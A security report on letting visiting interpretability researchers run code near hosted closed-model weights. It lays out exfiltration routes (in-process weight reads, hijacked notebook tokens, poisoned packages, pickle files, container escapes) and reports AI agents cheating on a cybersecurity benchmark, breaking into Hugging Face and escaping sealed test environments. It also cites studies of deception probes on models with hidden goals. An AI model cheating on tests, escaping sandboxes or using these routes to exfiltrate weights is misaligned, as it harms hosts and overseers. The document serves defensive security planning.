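# Letting visiting researchers run their own code near hosted AI model weights

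## What the host is protecting and from whom

Developers of closed AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep those models on computers they control. Customers send text to a model and receive text back, without getting access to the model itself. Researchers who want to find out why a model behaves as it does often need to inspect the calculations inside it, and sometimes to change them.

One way to meet that need is to bring researchers to the model. The host, which is the organisation that stores the model, runs it and decides who may study it, admits outside researchers for weeks or months, either on its premises or remotely. In the most permissive version, visitors write their own programs, bring software libraries of their choosing and run everything on machines that hold the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de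 facto white-box" access (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). An outsider with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access has full access to the model. With de facto white-box access, a visitor can run any process on the system but cannot copy the model's parameters. The difficulty is preventing that copying while letting visitors run any process they choose.

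### Weights, activations, gradients and logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists. The simplest kind of layer computes its output y from its input x as y = f(Wx + b), where W is a large table of numbers, b is a shorter list and f is a fixed function. Training sets the numbers in W and b, called weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model reads. The lists x and y are activations, intermediate results that change with the text.

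The model's computation ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The formula p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j) converts the logits z into probabilities, and the model picks its next token according to them.

The gradient of a quantity, such as the model's prediction error, lists how much that quantity would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to decide which way to adjust each one. A researcher may use gradients with respect to the activations to find out which parts of the computation an answer depended on.

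A host's first concern is the file that contains the weights, because the weights are the model. But code that can read a layer's inputs and outputs may also be able to recover its weights. If a layer computes Wx + b and W has n columns, n + 1 suitable inputs and their outputs are enough to find every number in W and b by solving simultaneous equations. Ordinary queries also reveal information about a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites work in which Nicholas Carlini and others stole part of a commercial language model. It also mentions distillation, in which someone trains a replica on a model's answers.

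### Why nobody can recall a copy

Producing a model's weights is very expensive, but using them is cheap. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs. According to RAND, the thief would also need computing power, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The figures are two years old, but the gap is so wide that their age hardly matters.

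A developer enforces its rules through its own servers. It can close an account, filter requests or withdraw a model from sale, but none of these measures affects a copy on somebody else's machine. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that models with public weights come with "no undo button". Anyone can download the weights, pass them on indefinitely, and cheaply remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. They are writing about deliberate releases, but theft has the same result, and the host may never notice it if the thief keeps the file private.

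In February 2023, Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and within weeks the whole model, including its weights, was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and blame a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection. They quote a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from two US senators, who objected that Meta had shared the model without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model". RAND considers the episode an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and mentions a second, arguable case at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

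Meta had checked who the researchers were, but that check could not protect the file once it was out of Meta's control. The case therefore supports hosting, since a host never hands the file over. It also shows that approving researchers gives little protection on its own.

### Outside access in late 2026

Until recently, few outsiders had access to a closed model's internals. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell found that most external assessments were black-box, and described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products. Developers that grant more access do so through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports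 that evaluators also often received only the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some stage of training), shortly before release.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guideline that helps developers comply with the AI Act, pushes for more access. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary, signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal model components and to versions without safety mitigations where appropriate. The Code does not define appropriate access, so a developer could offer anything from a query service to a workspace beside the servers and claim to comply.

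Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, made larger promises in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Both pledged to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive such access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

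OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations and promises them a secure, on-site environment. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will run two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the task closest to research on model internals. It will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending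 on the evaluation, which includes checkpoints, source code and training data. The phrase "receive access" could cover running a checkpoint or reading the file that contains it, which are different privileges.

Critics think OpenAI's embedded evaluation programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the programme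 does not meet Altman's commitment.

This dispute is largely about conversations and documents, and so are the companies' worries. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they fear embedded staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and that the remedies under discussion include having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two labs at once. An employee watching a visitor may well notice them photographing a screen, but is much less likely to notice what a few thousand lines of imported library code are doing.

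In both companies' programmes, the developer is also the host. A neutral host, which would hold closed weights from several developers and admit researchers on its own terms, may exist or be in preparation elsewhere. Such a host would conflict with RAND's security recommendation that no third-party service should have access to the weights.

### Four ways a visitor becomes a danger

A visitor may mean harm from the start. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an attacker gets an accomplice hired. Getting an accomplice into a visitor programme could be easier, since a host that takes in many researchers for short stays learns less about each of them. The security experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

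An honest visitor can lose control of an account or a laptop. In August 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to get in as a trusted third party and took large volumes of data. A visiting researcher's stolen login could give an attacker the same kind of access, and the login may be stored on a university machine that the host does not control.

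Visitors can also expose weights by mistake. One might save a debugging file that contains a block of weights and then copy the folder to shared storage. Hurel and colleagues anticipate that a weight file could be exposed through misconfigured cloud storage. They also describe a real lapse in which an Anthropic contractor left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone with the link, though there was no sign that anyone misused it.

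The newest danger comes from visitors who let an AI agent write and launch their experiments. The agent works with the visitor's permissions, but the host's background checks on the visitor don't cover it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off, then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Both cases involved the developers' own agents in cybersecurity tests, where the task was to break into systems, so they are indirect evidence about a coding assistant that trains a classifier. They still show that an agent can cross a boundary its developers believed was closed, without anyone telling it to.

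Vetting helps with malicious visitors and training helps with careless ones, but neither does much against a stolen login or a misbehaving agent. In all four cases, the weights leave because a program running under a visitor's name reads them and something moves them off the host's systems. A control that acts on the program works without the host having to guess which case it faces.

It is hard to establish how often any of this happens. Hurel and colleagues illustrate each of their risk categories with real incidents, but none involves a visiting researcher stealing closed weights at a host's facility. The closest is LLaMA, where the researchers already had the file. The lack of such a case is weak reassurance, because visitors have had deep access to few closed models and, as Hurel and colleagues note, disclosure of incidents remains limited. Many of RAND's national security interviewees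 also said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### RUSI's access levels and risk ratings

Hurel and colleagues borrow a scale of three access levels from earlier work by Jacob Charnock and others. At AL1 an evaluator can query the model and see its outputs, and gets only basic documentation. At AL2 the evaluator also gets part of the internals, such as output token probabilities or selected activations, and may be able to fine-tune the model. At AL3 the evaluator has full access to the weights, activations, gradients, architecture and training data.

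They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each of several risks. High means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. Medium means it meaningfully helps, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings for the three types that matter most to a host running visitors' code are below, and a dash means they gave no rating.

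| Risk | Reading internals | Writing to internals | Compute infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to rebuild it | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with the model | – | High | Medium |
| Bypassing its safeguards | Medium | High | Low |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | High |
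| Access that outlasts its term | – | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the highest risk overall. For a host that mainly fears losing the weights, read access is the greater concern, because the table's high ratings for theft and accidental exposure are both in that category. Tampering is also easier to undo than theft or exposure if visitors alter a temporary copy that the host deletes afterwards.

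The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative rather than conclusive. They rest on published research, reported incidents and consultations with 39 experts, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project. The matrix rates each type of access separately, but a visitor who runs code beside the weights may be reading internals, changing them and using the host's processors all at once. The paper also concentrates on risks that people cause, deliberately or accidentally, so the ratings cover little of the risk from a misbehaving agent.

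### RAND's rule on permitted interfaces

RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which protects against amateurs, to SL5, which protects against the top operations of the most capable states. SL3 is the first level whose threat model includes insiders, so it is the natural minimum for a facility that hosts visiting researchers. An SL3 system can probably withstand criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

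Its requirement on "permitted interfaces" lets authorised users reach the weights only through software that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying, which rules out direct read access even for trusted staff. Any code that touches the weights should have as small an attack surface as possible, offer only simple forms of access and use minimal, well-established external code.

A typical experiment on model internals breaks each part of this requirement. The researcher's program loads the weights into memory it controls and can then read any of them. The program can do whatever its author likes, so the access is far from simple. It also imports libraries that the host did not choose. RAND observes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives full weight access and so fails the requirement.

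The conflict is not total, because RAND suggests three kinds of interface and two of them admit arbitrary code. (The demand for simple access must then apply to the host's own interface software, or the rule would contradict itself.)

The strictest kind of interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes two functions, one that accepts input vectors and returns the results of the final layer, and another that accepts gradients at the final layer and returns gradients at the input. Neither returns the activations in between, which are the subject of most research on model internals. Certification is harder than it sounds. A function that returns a single weight by its position looks trivial, but calling it in a loop copies the whole model. RAND also warns about a function that runs the model with any loss the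 user supplies and returns the result, since a user could define a loss whose value encodes a weight.

The next kind of access lets users run whatever code they like in a secure environment that caps total output, for example at less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. RAND gives the examples of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit. RAND advises hosts to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size, since a thief could store each number at lower precision. For a one-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which one researcher using the entire monthly quota would need more than eight years to steal. RAND suggests a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts with quotas, and an attacker who controlled all 50 would need two months. A quota per person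 therefore protects much less than a cap on the whole facility, and the difference grows with each additional visitor.

The last kind is an isolated network, which is a computer or room with no outside connections. People there may use any code and see any output, but they may not bring electronic devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, though costly and hard to scale.

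RAND also limits the number of people to 100 who can run arbitrary code under an output cap and 50 who can use an isolated network. The host's own researchers presumably count toward the same totals, so admitting dozens of outsiders would use up many of the places available to staff.

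## What research on model internals needs from the host

Before choosing any protection, a host should ask four questions about each project: what the researcher must read (the model's answers, activations, gradients or weights), what they must change, what computation the project adds to running the model, and what they must take away at the end. Requests for "access to internals" can differ greatly on these points. For example, of two researchers who both ask for activations, one may leave with a file smaller than a photograph, while the other may want several times more data than the weights contain.

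### What each method involves

Sampling, in which the researcher sends the model text and collects its answers, needs the least from the host. The researcher can learn more if the host also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, but the researcher can calculate its probability by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens and exponentiating the sum.

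A probe is a small classifier that detects a fact or state from the activations. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is an activation, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, b is a learned number and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. To build a deception probe, a researcher runs the model on transcripts labelled honest or deceptive, records the activations and adjusts w and b until p separates the two groups. If the probe works on new transcripts, the activations contain information about deception, though the model may not use it.

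Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations influences its output. During a run, the researcher replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. A common choice of v is the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. If the model's behaviour shifts as α grows, the direction has some influence.

Activation patching locates such influence more precisely. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", then repeats the second run with one activation copied in from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information about the country. Testing every combination of 100 layers and 20 tokens takes 2,000 runs and yields 2,000 scores.

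Researchers using a sparse autoencoder don't have to decide in advance what to look for. The network takes an activation x, computes f = max(0, Ex + c), and then tries to rebuild x as Df + d, where E and D are large tables of learned numbers and c and d are short lists of them. It is trained to rebuild x accurately while keeping nearly every entry of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and a person can sometimes tell what it stands for by reading the texts that activate it.

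Circuit tracing links features into a causal chain from the prompt to the answer. One approach uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a component's output from its input, so they can replace it. The researcher then traces which features affect which others, usually with gradients, and checks the result by changing activations.

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples. Researchers use it to find abilities that earlier training has hidden. Researchers can also analyze the weights without using any text. For instance, a singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, which ranks directions by how much the matrix amplifies them.

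| Method | Read | Change | Compute | Take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and log-probabilities | Answers and token scores | Nothing | Ordinary runs | Text and scores |
| Probes | Activations at chosen layers and tokens | Nothing | Training of a small classifier | The probe and its accuracy |
| Steering | Activations, to find a direction | Activations during a run | Averages and repeated runs | The direction and the steered answers |
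| Activation patching | Activations from one run | Activations in another run | One run for each place tested | One score for each place |
| Sparse autoencoders | Hundreds of millions of activations | Nothing in training; activations when testing features | A long training job on graphics processors | The autoencoder and example texts |
| Circuit tracing | Activations at many layers, usually gradients | Activations, to check the result | Transcoders for many layers, then backward passes | A graph of features, sometimes the transcoders |
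| Fine-tuning | Answers and losses | The weights, or a small add-on to them | Training of the model | Test results; the new weights can stay |
| Weight analysis | The weight matrices | Nothing | Decompositions and comparisons of matrices | Statistics and plots |

Only the last two rows touch the weights themselves. The list is current, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same families of interpretability methods, which study how a model's internals produce its behaviour. It also covers model diffing, the comparison of two models' internals, which doubles what the host must keep running.

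### How much data the methods use

If a model's activations each contain 10,000 numbers stored at 2 bytes apiece, one activation, at one layer and for one token, takes 20 kilobytes (KB). A million of them, a reasonable training set for a simple probe, take 20 gigabytes (GB). The finished probe has 10,001 learned numbers and takes about 20 KB, roughly a millionth of the size of its training data.

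A sparse autoencoder needs many more examples, because it can learn a feature only from examples that contain it. Five hundred million activations take up 10 terabytes (TB). With 100,000 features, the tables E and D have 100,000 × 10,000 entries each, or two billion numbers in total, which take up 4 GB.

Recent work suggests that 20 GB is a low estimate for a serious deception probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes the low-data version, which takes one activation from every layer at the last token of each response. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, reading six layers of each model. Their simplest probes use one token per transcript, or about 918,000 activations, which take up 18 GB at the sizes above. Their strongest probes read every token of the transcript's last exchange, which would take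 1.8 TB if that exchange averages 100 tokens. Performance was still improving at the full dataset size, so the next team will probably want more data.

The number of activations used to train sparse autoencoders varies widely, and 500 million is within the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used five million activations from small models such as GPT-2. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used 150 million tokens for each autoencoder on models with seven or eight billion parameters (roughly, weights), and typically trained 36 autoencoders per model across six layers. Repeating that training with activations of 20 KB each would produce 18 TB of training data for the six layers. The 36 finished autoencoders would take up 144 GB at 4 GB each.

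The host may be able to store much less than this, because a training run can go through the same stored batch many times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) fixed the total number of activations an autoencoder sees in training at 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion, and varied how many of them were distinct. Quality, measured as the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces, rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off. At a total of 1.28 billion, an autoencoder with 128,000 features trained on 160 million distinct activations came within half a percentage point of the best result. That cut the storage from 9.54 to 1.19 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 TB).

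Based on those results, an autoencoder with 100,000 features would need 80 to 160 million distinct activations. For the model above, that is 1.6 to 3.2 TB instead of 10. The host should be cautious about relying on this saving, because the largest models tested had eight billion parameters, each setting of the main experiment was run only once, and a stricter quality standard sometimes doubled the number of activations needed.

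Rare features are the bigger worry. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature occurs with probability p, it is missing from U independent activations with probability (1 − p)^U, and replaying those activations cannot recover it. If a feature occurs once in 100 million tokens, the chance of missing it is 45 per cent with 80 million activations and less than 1 per cent with 500 million. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real chances would be higher. Safety researchers often look for things a model rarely does, and missing these features barely changes average reconstruction quality. A host that sets a small storage limit because average quality looks good may therefore prevent researchers from finding the most interesting features.

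Instead of storing activations, researchers can generate them while the autoencoder trains and discard them after use. This saves disk space but uses much more processor time if several autoencoders could have shared one stored set.

### A host with 40 visitors and four projects

In this example, a host holds a closed model with one trillion parameters and has admitted 40 visitors, who are working on four projects. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take 2 TB. Deploying such a model efficiently requires multiple terabytes of GPU memory spread over several connected machines (Bau 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*). Few universities could run it even if the developer gave them the weights.

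The first group is building a deception probe. They bring labelled transcripts, read about a million activations and want to leave with a probe and a table of results. If they also want to test whether the probe detects a lie that no reader could spot, they will need permission to fine-tune the host's model, although the project's title mentions only a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran that test on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it.

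Another group is training a sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features on 500 million activations. They don't change the model, but they need either 10 TB of storage or a long reservation on the processors, and they want to take the 4 GB autoencoder with them when they leave.

The third project studies attention, the step in which each token gathers information from earlier ones. The model does this through many parallel units called heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token, and these weights make up the head's attention pattern. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each pattern contains about 50 million numbers, or 100 MB. A model with 100 layers of 100 heads each would produce 1 TB of patterns from a single text. Fast inference software generally avoids writing these patterns to memory. The visitors have written their own GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics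 processor, to reduce each pattern to a few statistics as the processor computes it.

The last group wants to search the weight matrices for structure that recurs across layers. They don't need prompts or activations, but they do need to read up to 2 TB of weights and take away a few plots and lists of singular values. A square matrix with 10,000 rows has 10,000 singular values, which fit in 20 KB. But anyone who has the full decomposition can multiply U, Σ and V to recover the matrix.

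| Project | Data read inside the facility | Result to take away |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 20 GB of activations, more for larger probes | 20 KB for each layer probed |
| Sparse autoencoder | 10 TB of activations, perhaps 2 to 3 TB with replay | 4 GB |
| Attention experiment | About 1 TB per long text if stored in full | A few megabytes of statistics |
| Weight analysis | Up to 2 TB of weights | About 20 KB per matrix |

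How much data a project reads is a poor guide to how much it must export. The attention and weight projects handle terabytes but need to export almost nothing. The autoencoder project is harder to accommodate because the autoencoder the visitors make is itself large, and if a host often lets large files out, it is easier to hide part of the weights among them.

### What researchers say they need

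For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Bucknall and Trager examined how the teams behind 66 AI safety papers had accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 used models the team could access internally, usually because their own organisation had built them, 9 used open models, and 2 combined several kinds of access. None relied only on an API. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took up. One said that interpretability research requires "full code access to the model in some complicated way".

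Bucknall and Trager's evidence dates from April 2023, and parts of it are out of date. Their interviewees thought that no interpretability technique was mature enough for the largest models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues have since trained probes on an open model with 397 billion parameters. The sample also started from the publications of five AI organisations, so it leans towards people with models of their own. Even so, the finding about internals fits the table of methods well. It is therefore odd that Bucknall and Trager leave reading activations out of the core features they recommend for a research API, which are information about the model, logits, stable versions, fine-tuning and families of related models.

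*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors access to a model's internals. An auditor who can only send queries may find a failure, but there are so many possible inputs that finding none proves little. The paper's example is testing whether a model flatters its users' political views. Queries can only supply examples of answers that look even-handed. If a classifier trained on the internals cannot tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two differently.

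For a host, the most relevant part of Casper and colleagues' paper is its comparison of access levels. De facto white-box access, which lets researchers do everything except copy the parameters, permits every attack, interpretability method and fine-tuning technique that full white-box access does. In principle, then, researchers can use all the same methods on a hosted model. Casper and colleagues concede that designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure at once was still an open problem. They relied on a review of the literature and did not audit the same model under different levels of access.

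*Telling FIBS* comes closer to such a test. Its best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent at detecting steps in which an AI agent pursued a hidden task, against 97.7 per cent for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one.) The margin is thin, but it looks larger at the strict settings a real monitor would need. With the threshold set so that 1 per cent of harmless steps raise an alarm, one probe on the 397-billion-parameter model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a strong language model reading the transcript.

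In the same paper, however, a simpler method did as well as the main probe on the models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for the probe. A researcher with that question could have worked with only the access in the top row of the table of methods, so a host should ask whether simpler access would do before it grants more.

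Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider the narrower task of finding out before release whether a model can do serious harm. They value log-probabilities because evaluators can estimate performance directly instead of sampling repeatedly, and activations because attacks on the internals can expose behaviour that prompts miss. They also treat time as part of access. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is very little time to collect hundreds of millions of activations, train an autoencoder and work out what its features mean.

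These three studies all favour wider access, but they should not be counted as independent evidence, because Casper co-authored the paper by Charnock and colleagues and Bucknall co-authored Casper's. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reaches a compatible view based on the needs of ordinary science. Open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but questions about how training shaped a model often also require training data, checkpoints and gradients. For the example host, each extra checkpoint means another 2 TB to store and protect.

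### Results that outsiders cannot check

Some findings about closed models depend on access that few people have. In 2024, Adly Templeton and others trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can read about the resulting features but cannot rerun the experiment. In 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues probed nine models for deception, all with open weights. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only as monitors that read text through the providers' APIs, where blocked requests lowered the monitors' results. Only the developers of those two models, or people they admit, can test whether the same probes work on them.

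Researchers often study an open model and hope that their conclusions carry over to closed ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The researchers removed parts of the input one at a time and recorded how the odds of each answer changed, which shows what the answer depended on. Pairs of models agreed considerably more on answers than on which parts of the input mattered. The gap shrank once the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed in cases where both models were right. An open model is therefore least reliable as a substitute when models make mistakes, and safety researchers often want to study those mistakes.

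Chlenski and colleagues also found that attention patterns were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input mattered. Researchers can measure that directly by deleting parts of the input, which requires no internal access. Those running the attention project at the example host would have to explain what attention patterns add to such tests.

### Research that can do without the weights

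Most machine-learning research arguably needs no direct access to weights, with work on model internals the main exception. People who write prompts, build datasets or measure abilities need only the model's outputs. Even in training, the researcher can choose the examples, the loss and when to update, while the host's software does the arithmetic that involves the weights, as in Tinker, a training interface from the company Thinking Machines.

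An AI company could protect its weights by keeping most of its staff away from them and closely monitoring the rest. This approach is less useful to a facility for visiting interpretability researchers, because almost all of its visitors need access to the weights.

Probes, steering, patching and sparse autoencoders work on activations, but the researcher does not always have to see them. Bucknall and Trager observe that a researcher can train a probe without viewing the exact activations, and can learn from setting a component to zero without knowing its previous value. One of their interviewees thought researchers could map where a model handles a piece of information without seeing the underlying numbers. Another interviewee objected that any such service would still reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's components.

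A working system gives this some support. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues describe a service that lets researchers write an experiment on their own computers and run it on a large open model hosted elsewhere. The experiment can read and alter activations during the run, and the researcher receives only the values marked for saving. Bau, who works on the same project and has an interest in its adoption, claimed in 2024 that this lets users do "the full range of legitimate work" with minimal downloads. The system he was describing was to begin with open models.

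By this arithmetic, he is right about probes and patching, where the results are tiny. His claim holds for the sparse autoencoder only if the host supplies storage and processors for the whole training job and the visitors leave the finished autoencoder inside. If they take a full set of 36 autoencoders, they will remove 144 GB. By RAND's one-tenth estimate, a thief would need only 200 GB of the weights.

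Two of the four projects are still hard to support this way. The weight analysis has to read the weight matrices, and the attention experiment has to run the visitors' own GPU kernel on the processors that hold the model.

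## How researchers' code can reach the weights

Visitors who are used to open models will want to run their own code near the weights even when their project doesn't require it. On an open model, a short script loads the weights, passes some text through the model and records what the researcher wants to study. The same script on a host's machine could copy every weight without exploiting a security flaw.

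### Scripts that load the model

An operating system runs each program as a process with its own region of memory. The kernel, its core program, stops one process from reading another's memory, but it doesn't stop code inside a process from reading that process's own memory. When a Python script loads a model, the weights become ordinary variables that one line of code can print, save to a file or pass to a function in an imported library. A visitor who loads the model only to record activations at layer 40 can still read the weights of every layer.

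Wrapping the model in Python software that offers only approved functions, such as one that returns activations, does not protect the weights from other code in the same process. That code can look inside the wrapper's objects and find the weights there. To protect the weights, the wrapper must run in a separate process under a separate user account, and the visitor's program must send it requests. The separate account matters because Linux lets one program inspect the memory of another that belongs to the same user, as debuggers do, unless an administrator restricts this.

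Spreading the model over many processors doesn't protect the weights either. The 2 TB model in the example might occupy 32 graphics processors, each with 62.5 GB of weights. A distributed experiment starts one copy of the script for each processor, and together the copies can read all the weights.

The logs of such a theft look much like those of honest work. The storage system records that the visitor's account read the weight files, as it does for every experiment that loads the model. The host can learn more from what a job writes. A probe project should produce a 20 KB file for each layer, so the host has reason to question a job that writes 60 GB. The host has to do this quickly, because at 2 GB per second a program can copy the whole model to another disk in about 17 minutes.

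### Notebook kernels

Many researchers work in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with blocks of code. A process called the kernel runs the blocks one at a time and keeps every variable in memory until someone stops the process. This suits research on large models because the researcher can load a model once and try out ideas for days. But the weights also stay in memory all that time, so anyone who gets hold of the visitor's laptop could potentially reach them.

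Notebook servers such as Jupyter usually check a password or a token, a long secret string that the browser sends with each request. Anyone with a valid token can run code in the notebook kernel. An attacker who steals one can therefore reach weights the kernel has already loaded, and the storage logs will record no new read of the weight files.

A saved notebook is also a poor record of what its owner ran. Researchers run blocks out of order, edit them and delete them, and the file keeps only the latest version of each remaining block and its output. An attacker can run a block, delete it and leave the file looking as it did before. IPython, the usual notebook kernel for Python, keeps a history of commands, but by default it stores that history in a file the user can alter. For a trustworthy record, the host has to copy each block on its way to the kernel. Even that copy may not show everything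 that ran, because a block can be a single line that fetches a program from elsewhere and runs it.

Stolen sessions leave some signs. The same token may arrive from two networks within an hour, or a notebook kernel may start running code at 3 a.m. after a week idle. File size is also worth watching, because notebooks store their outputs, including images, inside the file. A notebook that grows from 200 KB to 300 MB may contain harmless plots or a block of weights encoded as an image.

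### Packages and files that run code

A visitor's script imports packages written by other people, and those packages import more. Importing a package runs its code with the visitor's permissions, and installing one can too. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, the software used in most machine-learning research. For about five days, people who installed the Linux test version of PyTorch received the attacker's package. It gathered files from their home folders, including the keys they used to log in to other machines, and sent them out disguised as domain name lookups.

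The victims had installed well-known software from its usual source. Importing a package compromised in this way into a script that loads a closed model would give the attacker's code access to the weights. Inspecting packages beforehand can catch some of these attacks, but an interpretability library may depend on dozens of packages that change every few weeks.

Loading a data file can also run code. Python's built-in format for saving objects, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and these instructions can call any function on the machine. PyTorch long used pickle for model files, so a visitor who loaded a colleague's sparse autoencoder could run whatever code was hidden in the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default accepted only numbers and a short list of simple object types. Researchers can turn this check off, and they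 are tempted to when an older file will not load. The safetensors format avoids the problem because it holds only numbers and a description of their layout. Some published models also come with their own Python code, which loading software runs if the user agrees.

The host can look for a Python process that starts a command shell, reads login keys or contacts an unfamiliar domain when it should only be loading a file. The host should also log domain-name lookups, because the PyTorch attacker used them to carry data and many firewalls let them through.

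### Containers

A container bundles a program with its libraries and gives it a separate set of files, processes and network connections. Research clusters use containers widely because visitors can bring their own software without disturbing anyone else's. But all containers on a machine share its operating-system kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the kernel, or in the privileged software that starts containers, can give one visitor control of the machine and every other container on it.

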